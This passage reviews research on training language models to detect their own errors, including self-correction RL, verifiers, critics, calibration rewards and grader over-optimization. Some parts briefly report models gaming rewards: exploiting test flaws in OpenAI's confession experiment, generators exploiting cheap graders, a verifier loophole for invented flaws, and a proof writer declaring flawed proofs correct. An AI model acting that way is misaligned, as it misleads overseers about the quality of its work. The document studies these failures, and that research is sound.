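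Kumar and colleagues summarise the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because an 11.2-point loss between attempts became a 4.4-point gain. Nearly all of it came from spoiling fewer right answers:

| Share of all problems | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Programming, before | Programming, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer fixed | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
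| Right answer spoiled | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, the model fixed 29 problems, up from 23. Because it also had fewer wrong answers to fix, its success rate on those rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The programming results, from a different model (Gemini 1.0 Pro), look more like real error correction because most of the improvement came from fixing wrong programs. However, that test set has only 164 problems.

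SCoRe also improved accuracy more than voting alone did with the same amount of computation. Voting on 32 answers per problem improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, having the model revise each one and then voting improved it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction. The model generated the answers used in training, but the labels came from the answer key, although the researchers describe the data as entirely self-generated. Because the model never states whether an answer is right, we can't tell from the results how often it noticed an error and how often it just solved the problem again.

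### Rewarding verdicts

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained detection directly. They asked whether a model that learns to solve problems also learns to check its solutions, and whether training only on checking improves both abilities. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step goes as follows:

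1. **Sample.** The current model writes eight answers to each problem in a batch, so the data are on-policy.
2. **Label.** A program compares each answer with the answer key and marks it right or wrong.
3. **Filter.** The program discards malformed and overlong answers. It also discards every problem for which all eight answers were wrong.
4. **Balance.** From what remains, it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems.
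5. **Judge.** The model sees a problem with one of its own answers and writes a verdict. It does this eight times for each answer.
6. **Reward.** A verdict earns a reward if it matches the label. The model gets no reward for solving the problem.

Without the balancing step, the model could collect most of the available reward without checking anything. Early in training, when most of its answers are wrong, it could call every answer wrong. Later, when most are right, it could approve every answer.

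The training algorithm scores each of the eight verdicts on an answer by subtracting their average reward from the verdict's own reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two verdicts are right and earn 1 each, while the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right verdict scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes verdicts like the right ones more likely. If all eight verdicts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that answer. The method therefore works best on judgements the model already gets right some of the time. The filter in step 3 narrows training further by removing the problems the model always fails, even though those may produce the errors that most need detecting.

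For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained other copies of the models only to solve the problems. Both kinds of training ran for 1,000 steps. They then asked all the models to judge solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written:

| Share of verdicts correct | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
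| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

A thousand steps of training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to check solutions (top row), while the same amount of training to check them added almost 17 points. But this model started below 50%, the average score from tossing a coin, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias, such as a strong lean towards one verdict. For the two larger models, training to check added 5 or 6 points. For the largest, training to solve added only 0.7 points less than training to check.

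The smallest model is also a weak test of whether learning to solve problems helps with checking, because training improved its solving only slightly. Using a vote over its answers to one set of competition problems, its score rose from 52.2% to 54.2%, so its checking was unlikely to improve much either. All the percentages in the table are plain accuracy, so they don't separate missed errors from false alarms.

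Judging another model's solutions is not quite self-verification. For a model's verdicts on its own answers, Chen and colleagues plotted the smallest model's accuracy over the course of training. It rose clearly with training to check and didn't improve with training to solve. They also tested whether the verdicts were of any use, by having the model write several answers, judge each one, and combine the verdicts with a majority vote. The table shows how many percentage points the verdicts added to the vote:

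| Set of problems | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| OlympiadBench | −0.1 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Minerva | −3.6 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.4 |

Training the model to check answers made its verdicts slightly helpful, where before they had been useless or harmful. The gain on AIME 2025 is only one problem out of 30. These effects are much smaller than the 17-point gain in the first table, perhaps because voting already removes many of the errors that a detector would catch.

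In another test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the models had to continue them. Models trained to check their answers reached the right answer clearly more often than the others, so the training seems to help them notice errors while they work as well as afterwards.

Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that models trained only to check answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. Across six sets of problems, the smallest model averaged 21.7% accuracy when trained to check and 20.2% when trained to solve. The largest averaged 38.4% and 38.9%, and its solutions were about a quarter as long when it was trained to check. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better than training only to solve, with accuracy of 22.7% for the smallest model and 40.3% for the largest. Developers may therefore not have to choose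 between fewer errors and better detection, at least with small models and mathematics. The researchers lacked the computing power to test models above 7 billion parameters, and the gain in checking was smallest for the 7-billion-parameter model.

An answer key can also help a model check its work without any change to the model's weights. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026), in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, ran a model several times on each training question and used the key to find the questions it always got wrong. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, then wrote an explanation of each mistake, a corrected solution and a general principle. For a new question, the system retrieves the most similar cases, and the original model compares its answer with them. The system also flags answers the model is uncertain about, because the comparison alone misses too many errors. Simply showing GPT-3.5 the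 retrieved cases before it answered raised its average accuracy over nine tests from 61.2% to 66.0%. Some of that improvement comes from the stronger model's knowledge.

### What false alarms do in a loop of corrections

Chen and colleagues scored verdicts, but a product usually acts on them. If the system rewrites every answer the detector flags, each false alarm puts a right answer at risk. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied such a loop in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. Without training the models, they asked them to write solutions one complete step at a time. The model then judges its answer and, if it marks the answer wrong, names the first faulty step. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

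The models were fairly good at finding the faulty step. In solutions that the answer key showed were wrong, the part before the step they chose was free of errors 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 30% to 45% when the models wrote ordinary continuous reasoning. Restarting from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to produce the right answer. Three other models judged which step was wrong, and all three agreed in only 51% of cases, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing the two formats.

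Deciding whether the answer was wrong in the first place was the weak point. The researchers tried four rules for flagging an answer, one based on a single verdict and three based on nine:

| Rule for flagging an answer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict says wrong | 68.3% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine says wrong | 94.6% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
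| Most of nine say wrong | 70.2% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine say wrong | 34.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A rule that flags answers more readily catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Changing the rule only trades one against the other. The detector gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones only if the verdicts carry more information. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict hardly changed the rate of caught errors or false alarms, which suggests that the models' misjudgements were consistent rather than random. Under every rule, the share of right answers that the loop spoiled was larger than the share of wrong answers that it fixed.

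The models also appeared to get worse at recognising right answers as the loop went on. In later rounds, they flagged nearly all the wrong answers but also more and more of the right ones. However, Samanta and colleagues grouped the problems by the round in which the model finally accepted an answer, so each round contains different problems. In the later rounds, these are problems where the model had already rejected several answers, and they are probably the hardest for it to judge. The models' weights never changed, so the result doesn't show that repeated checking makes a model worse at detecting mistakes.

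The result from Samanta and colleagues doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues either. Chen and colleagues used labels to change the model's weights and measured its verdicts, while Samanta and colleagues left the weights unchanged and measured what happened when the system acted on the verdicts. A detector trained with Chen and colleagues' method might do better in a system that acts on its verdicts, but neither study tested this. Samanta and colleagues suggest training for self-verification as future work.

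As a simple safeguard, the improved system goes back to the first answer if the loop runs out of rounds, or if the model calls an answer wrong but can't find a faulty step. Before this change, the loop spoiled 77.4% of the initially right answers in the first case and 51.3% in the second. When the model eventually accepted an answer, the loop had spoiled only 2.5% of the initially right answers and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. With the safeguard, the loop fixed more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round.

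### Rewarding honest confidence

A verdict of "right" or "wrong" doesn't show how sure the model is. A stated confidence can be more informative if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Ordinary training against an answer key doesn't encourage calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence along with each answer, and subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer really has a probability *p* of being right, the expected penalty is

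*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. Honest confidence is therefore the cheapest option. Squaring the difference is essential, as the example of an answer with a 60% chance of being right shows:

| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
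|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without squaring, the model would do best to claim certainty.

If the penalty were the whole reward, a model could avoid it entirely by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept the usual point for a right answer, which makes the expected reward *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For a model that reports its confidence honestly, this is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right also earns the most. In the example, the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the absurd one earns nothing.

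A calibrated model isn't necessarily good at detecting its own errors. If 60% of its answers are right, it could state 60% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but that wouldn't help anyone find the errors. The squared penalty does favour a model that can separate the answers more likely to be right from those less likely to be. If it could sort its answers into two equal groups, with a 90% chance of being right in one and a 30% chance in the other, and stated those chances, its average penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.15. Training can therefore reward a model for using any information it has about its own errors, but not for information it lacks. Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and that the ordinary right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse.

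OpenAI met the same limit in an experiment it published in December 2025. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", a report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The confession was rewarded only for honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model wasn't penalized for admitting a fault. The model often admitted to breaking instructions or exploiting a flaw in a test. The method failed when the model didn't know it had made a mistake, because a model that believes a false statement will honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

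### Tasks without an answer key

The experiments with answer keys show that training can improve a model's checking when a program can determine whether an answer is correct. But a program can't do this for most of the work people give to AI systems. A legal summary or a project plan has no single correct version to compare it with, and Kamoi and colleagues point out that many tasks lack a usable reward function. One earlier method rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference summary, but a summary can do that and still get a crucial fact wrong.

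It is also unclear how far the skill transfers. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on one set of programming problems and it improved on another, and the models of Chen and colleagues improved on several sets of mathematics problems, but in both cases the new problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The small generation-verification gap on trivia suggests that factual questions may be harder to improve on. Qu and colleagues expect that training a model to keep revising answers about facts it never learned would encourage it to make things up.

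Even in mathematics, an answer key usually gives only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty argument gets the label "right", and a detector trained on that label learns to approve the faulty argument. Such a key doesn't help with proofs, where the argument itself needs checking, so developers have turned to experts for the labels.

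## Experiments with repeated rounds of expert labelling

Experts can label only a small share of what a system produces, so in each round developers often have them label outputs that are difficult for the current detector. Researchers have tried versions of this with offensive messages, solutions to mathematical problems, code and proofs.

### Attacking a classifier and retraining it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used the method on a classifier that flags offensive messages. They first trained it on labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Online workers then tried to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe, so each success gave the researchers an already labelled example of an error. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected 1,000 of these messages, retrained the classifier on them along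 with all the earlier data, and had workers try to fool the new version.

Workers could earn up to five points and had two tries at each. The table shows how they did against each version and how that version performed on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

| Classifier | Attackers' average score | Recall on Wikipedia comments | Precision on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 of 5 | 81.5% | 85.3% |
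| After round 1 | 2.56 of 5 | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| After round 2 | 1.60 of 5 | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| After round 3 | – | 86.1% | 71.4% |

The retrained versions were much harder to fool. Attackers had to avoid swear words and relied more on negation and figurative language. Training on these attacks helped much more than training on 3,000 offensive messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. On held-out attacks, the classifier trained on attacks reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary offensive messages.

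The last two columns use the same comments for every version, so the changes come from the classifier alone. For every 100 offensive comments, the final version caught 86 instead of 82, but it also flagged about 35 harmless comments instead of 14. It may have flagged more harmless comments because it got no new examples of harmless messages that look offensive. Every attack message was offensive, and the harmless messages the researchers added were friendly small talk.

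The improvement also depended on the form of the attack. When attackers could reply to a conversation instead of writing a single message, their average score against the final version was 2.89. In one example, someone mentions a love of reading and gets the reply "reading the menu doesnt count". The classifier received only the reply, which is harmless by itself.

### Choosing which errors experts label

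OpenAI ran a longer loop for mathematics, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), to train a process reward model, a classifier that scores each step of a solution. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people marked each step as correct, wrong or ambiguous, stopping at the first wrong one. The reward model learned to predict these labels. Its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct, found by multiplying the probabilities for each step. A solution with twenty steps at 99% each scores 82%, while a solution with one step at 10% scores at most 10%.

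A random sample of solutions contains many obvious mistakes, and the detector learns little from them. Lightman and colleagues therefore mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current detector rated highly but that reached a wrong final answer. The detector must have misjudged at least one step in each. They did most of the labelling over ten rounds, retraining the detector between rounds and using the newest version to select the next batch. This method still needs an answer key to identify which highly rated solutions are wrong.

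The final training set contained about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions. To test the detector, the researchers had the generator write many solutions to each of 500 held-out competition problems and had the detector pick the best. Its choice was right for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a detector trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for a majority vote. Labels on the reasoning therefore seem to train a better detector than labels on the answer, although the two detectors also had different amounts of training data. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions, with labels from the large detector instead of people.

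These results don't show whether the repeated rounds helped. Testing that at full scale would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues again used the large detector in place of human labellers. When a small detector chose convincing wrong solutions for labelling, the labels were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions. But this selection happened only once. When the researchers retrained the small detector between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting detectors were no better. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help, but acknowledged having "no concrete evidence". The generator also stayed the same throughout, so the detector never encountered new kinds of error.

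### Training a critic on inserted bugs

A score doesn't tell a reviewer what is wrong. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI described CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that quotes passages from a piece of code and comments on the problem in each. Mistakes in real code are hard to use for training because the people who rate the critiques may not know what the mistakes are. The researchers therefore paid contractors to create them:

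1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs the current critic three times to confirm that it misses the bug at least once. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether a critique found the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contains trivial complaints or invented problems.
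4. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers replaced the critic in step 2 twice during data collection, so later bugs were hard for an early version of CriticGPT as well as for ChatGPT.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed considerably more often when they already had a description of a specific bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even at finding naturally occurring bugs, according to GPT-4 acting as the judge.

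CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did when reviewing the code themselves. On code with mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but McAleese and colleagues note that they sometimes didn't know a particular library and that better human reviewers surely exist. A person had already noticed the natural mistakes, so this test can't show how many unnoticed mistakes CriticGPT finds.

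The chance of finding a real bug rises with the number of complaints in a critique, and so does the chance of inventing one. To control this trade-off, the researchers had the critic generate 28 critiques of each answer and select the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*h*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets the bonus for each extra comment. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and include more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training a generator. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but many more than the human reviewers. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT.

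Like the theoretical detectors discussed earlier, CriticGPT became best at finding the types of error that its labels covered. Without the search over 28 critiques, it tended to leave out types that were rare among the inserted bugs.

In another experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. The results show that some of the original labels were wrong, and suggest that about three-quarters of CriticGPT's reports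 were wrong or concerned minor problems.

An early predecessor of CriticGPT didn't significantly improve contractors' accuracy in judging solutions to difficult competition programming problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled many programs to find correct ones but generated only one critique per program, and they suspect the critic didn't help because of this difference in computing power.

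### Why a fixed detector loses value

A critic can help people evaluate a generator, but developers also use detectors directly as a source of reward. This changes what the detector has to do, because training increases the share of outputs that pass, including wrong ones that the detector misses.

The example below assumes that training continues until every output passes, and that the ratio of right to wrong outputs among those that pass does not change.

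| Per 100 outputs (illustration) | Easy task, before | Easy task, after | Hard task, before | Hard task, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 97 | 1 | 33 |
| Wrong and flagged | 38 | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Wrong and missed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 67 |
| Recall | 95% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The detector stays the same while the generator improves at both tasks. But recall falls to zero because the only errors left are ones the detector misses. This hardly matters on the easy task, but on the hard task two-thirds of the outputs are now wrong, and the detector accepts all of them. A detector that looks excellent on the original outputs can therefore be unreliable when right answers are rare.

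Training can also make the generator worse. If the detector scores some kind of wrong output higher than correct output, further training makes the generator produce more of that wrong output. Researchers call this over-optimization. The detector's scores keep rising while a more reliable measure of quality falls.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured this on two tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. The models Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short stories and planned AI safety experiments, respectively. A much stronger model stood in for the expert, because paying people for that many judgements would be impractical. A copy of the weaker model served as a cheap grader. Training on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points out of 100 and the plans by 18. Training on the cheap grader's scores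 achieved only 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall, typically within a few hundred training steps.

Checking the grader against the expert beforehand gives only limited protection. Ye and Benton derive an approximate formula for how much one small training step changes the expert's average score:

Δ ≈ η · average of (*R* × *A*)

Here *R* is the expert's score for an output, *A* is the grader's score for that output minus its average score for the same prompt, and η is the step size. The formula predicts improvement if the grader tends to favour the same outputs as the expert. In practice, it overwhelmingly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. One possible reason is that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, can lower the expert's score by far more than the small gains the formula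 adds up.

The usual response is to collect fresh expert labels on what the generator now produces and retrain the grader on them. The errors the grader used to miss become training examples, so the generator is no longer rewarded for them. Ye and Benton tested whether this makes the grader more robust. They trained a new story writer from scratch against each of the graders from three successive rounds. At the start of training, all three graders agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps, the later graders agreed with the expert consistently better. The new writers achieved the full improvement with the graders from the second and third rounds, but not with the first, which had been trained only on stories by the untrained writer.

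The comparison started each time from the same generator, so it is fairly direct evidence that repeated labelling can improve a detector. But it covered only one task, with one or two training runs per method, and the grader scored story quality, which is not quite the same as finding errors.

### A verifier for mathematical proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same principle to proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), its researchers trained a proof-writing model and a verifier, which both criticises a proof and gives it a score. They improved the two in alternation. The work began with 17,503 problems from mathematics contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them:

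- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to reproduce these scores. If the experts gave a proof the score *s* and the verifier gave it *s*′, the verifier earned

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

as long as its response had the required format. An exact match earned 1, and an error of half a point earned 0.5.

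This reward has a loophole because it depends on the verifier's score but not on its criticism. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its fourth step. The verifier could report a nonexistent error in the second step, give the proof a score of 0, and earn the full reward. A developer who looked only at the scores would consider this verifier accurate, but its criticism would direct a mathematician or a model trying to repair the proof to the wrong step.

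#### Checking the criticism

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's critiques as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. They used these scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the flaws in a critique are real and whether they justify the verifier's score. Its rating *m* became an additional factor in the verifier's reward:

(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

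An invented flaw that gets a rating of 0 now earns nothing, even if the score is exactly right.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The true improvement may be smaller, because the meta-verifier produced the quality ratings and the verifier had just been trained to get high ratings from it.

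#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Having a good verifier didn't automatically give the proof writer good judgement. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added self-assessment to the generator's reward:

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

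Now *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score for it, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the written self-assessment. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1. A false self-assessment would normally get a lower *m* and so receive an even smaller reward than the table shows.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
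| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof fails, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. A good proof earns at least 0.76, so writing a bad one just to admit its faults would lower the reward. The generator does best if it looks for flaws and repairs them before it finishes.

The reward uses the plain difference between the scores rather than its square, so it doesn't encourage calibrated confidence, as explained earlier. It also takes the verifier's score as correct. If the generator detects a real flaw that the verifier missed and gives itself 0.5, it earns at most 0.88 instead of 1. This part of the training can therefore teach the generator to judge its work as well as the verifier does, but discourages it from doing better.

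#### Labelling new proofs automatically

The verifier has to improve too, because a stronger generator makes subtler errors. In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then trained the generator, starting from the verifier's weights. The next verifier started from a model that combined both abilities. New proofs needed new labels, and human labelling became slower as the problems grew harder. The researchers first had the verifier write several critiques of each proof to help the experts, then found that they could automate the whole procedure:

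1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the model performs *m* meta-verifications (*m* is a count here, not a rating). The critique counts as valid if most of these confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the critiques that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If none of the *n* attempts finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets the label 1.
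5. If neither rule applies, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

If a single critique has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of 16 independent critiques finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. More attempts also produce more false alarms, as Samanta and colleagues found when any one negative verdict out of nine flagged an answer. The meta-verification in step 2 is meant to remove these false alarms, and it is easier than finding a flaw from scratch.

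This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but give no figures. Step 4 is the weak point, because if the verifier never recognises a certain kind of flaw, more critiques won't help, and a faulty proof gets the label 1. Retraining then reinforces the mistake, as it does with other unnoticed errors. The verifier and meta-verifier first learned from expert labels, so the system didn't start from its own judgement alone, unlike the loops without outside labels in the next section.

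#### What the experts graded

Some of the published results rely on the judgement of mathematicians, and others rely on DeepSeek's own final verifier.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
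| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school contest | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems from the 2024 olympiad shortlist | Proofs improve over as many as eight attempts | Its own verifier |

The last two results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek trained the generator to satisfy successive versions of this verifier. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeek's model. The verifier may also miss flaws that remain after the generator revises its proofs.

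The expert grades are strong evidence that the system writes good proofs. For the three contests, it also used a lot of computing power. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 critiques of each proof, and revised the best proofs up to 16 times, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Error detection clearly contributed, since the critiques guided the revisions and the choice of the final proof, but the grades don't measure how much.

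The most direct evidence about detection is a comment by Shao and colleagues that, in these contests, the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and, for the other problems, the generator typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is encouraging, but the system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, so the comment about flaws covers only four. The paper doesn't report the verifier's recall or precision after each round, so we can't tell how much the repeated labelling improved the verifier.

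### The cost of expert labels

DeepSeek automated its labelling because experts became a bottleneck. Ye and Benton looked for ways to use fewer expert judgements. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. They compared this with two ways of updating a cheap grader between rounds: rewriting its instructions and fine-tuning it on the expert's written assessments.

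| How the grader learned | Stories: improvement achieved | Stories: saving in expert judgements | Plans: improvement achieved | Plans: saving in expert judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with fewer labels | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning with many labels | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | less than 10 times fewer |

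Each percentage is the share of the improvement from direct expert scoring that a method achieved. New instructions required the fewest resources, but most of their benefit came in the first round. After that, the generator had adapted to the grader, and further changes to the instructions did little. For the plans, they were no better than keeping the original instructions. Retraining the grader's weights worked better on both tasks.

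Selection and tracking used most of the expert judgements. For stories, the expert assessed just 10 examples for each new set of instructions, but another 800 to compare the candidate versions. It assessed 100 more after every 50 training steps to check whether over-optimization had begun, because the researchers found it hard to repair a generator once it had learned to exploit the grader. A developer who plans only for training labels could therefore run out of expert judgements before learning whether the grader still works.

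Fine-tuned graders didn't need such frequent checks, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals. However, the graders needed a large first batch of assessments, about 3,000 to 20,000 for stories, because training on a small number lowered their agreement with the expert.

Graders trained on the expert's written assessments lasted much longer before being over-optimized than a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores. The scores-only grader had as much data as the largest batch, but it was over-optimized within 200 steps in every round. Graders trained on written assessments learned equally well from the comments alone, without the scores. This suggests that experts should spend their time explaining what is wrong, not just scoring more outputs.

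Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing particularly informative examples, which had helped Lightman and colleagues a lot. Picking stories on which the grader's own scores varied most, or on which the grader disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. But Ye and Benton tested this only for instructions based on a handful of examples, whereas Lightman and colleagues were choosing thousands of solutions for training.

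Other developers have automated the labelling. In one method, which *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses for comparison, a model continues a partial solution eight times, and the outcomes determine the label for the steps so far. This needs no expert time but again requires a way to check the outcomes. The labels can also be wrong, because a good model may recover from a bad step and a poor one may fail after a good step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists such automated labelling and formal verification tools as successors to human step labels, and points out that generators can still exploit detectors trained in this way.

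### When the labellers make mistakes

People who label difficult work make many mistakes, even with careful supervision. Before the main phase of their project, Lightman and colleagues gave every labeller 30 test questions and accepted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They kept mixing test questions into the work and removed labellers whose work dropped too far in quality. They also told labellers the right final answer, which experts wouldn't have for a new problem.

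In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training on unreliable labels that nobody can easily fix. They used small language models to supply the labels for training larger ones on mathematics, database programming and safe instruction-following. The small models first wrote example answers, which contained many errors. They then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one, again with many errors.

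The standard way to use such comparisons is to train the generator to favour the chosen answers. The researchers did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With reliable comparisons, a small penalty worked best, and the generator improved. With unreliable ones, DPO brought little or no improvement, whether the penalty was small or large. A small penalty led to over-optimization, as the generator learned to produce answers the teacher wrongly preferred. A large penalty prevented this but also kept the generator from unlearning the errors it had copied from the example answers.

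Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to correct the training data instead:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it didn't see, so that it can't simply repeat the old answers.
3. Ask the teacher to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace the old answer if the teacher prefers the new one, changing at most 15% of the data per round.
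5. Train a new model from scratch on the corrected data, and repeat.

A new model trained from scratch doesn't inherit the previous model's errors, except through answers still in the data. This method beat DPO in all four tests with small models as teachers.

The researchers argue that the data improve as long as the teacher picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only if the new answers are about as good as the old ones or better. Suppose a share *a* of the old answers and a share *b* of the new ones are right, independently of each other, and the teacher picks the right answer with probability *q* when only one of the two is right. Without the 15% limit, the share of right answers changes by

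*q*(1 − *a*)*b* − (1 − *q*)*a*(1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this is positive whenever *q* is above 50%. But if 80% of the old answers and only 50% of the new ones are right, *q* must be above 80%. In the experiments, models trained on faulty answers usually outperformed the teachers who wrote them, which made the condition easier to meet. But replacing old answers without asking the teacher to compare them with the new ones made the model worse, so the comparisons were still essential.

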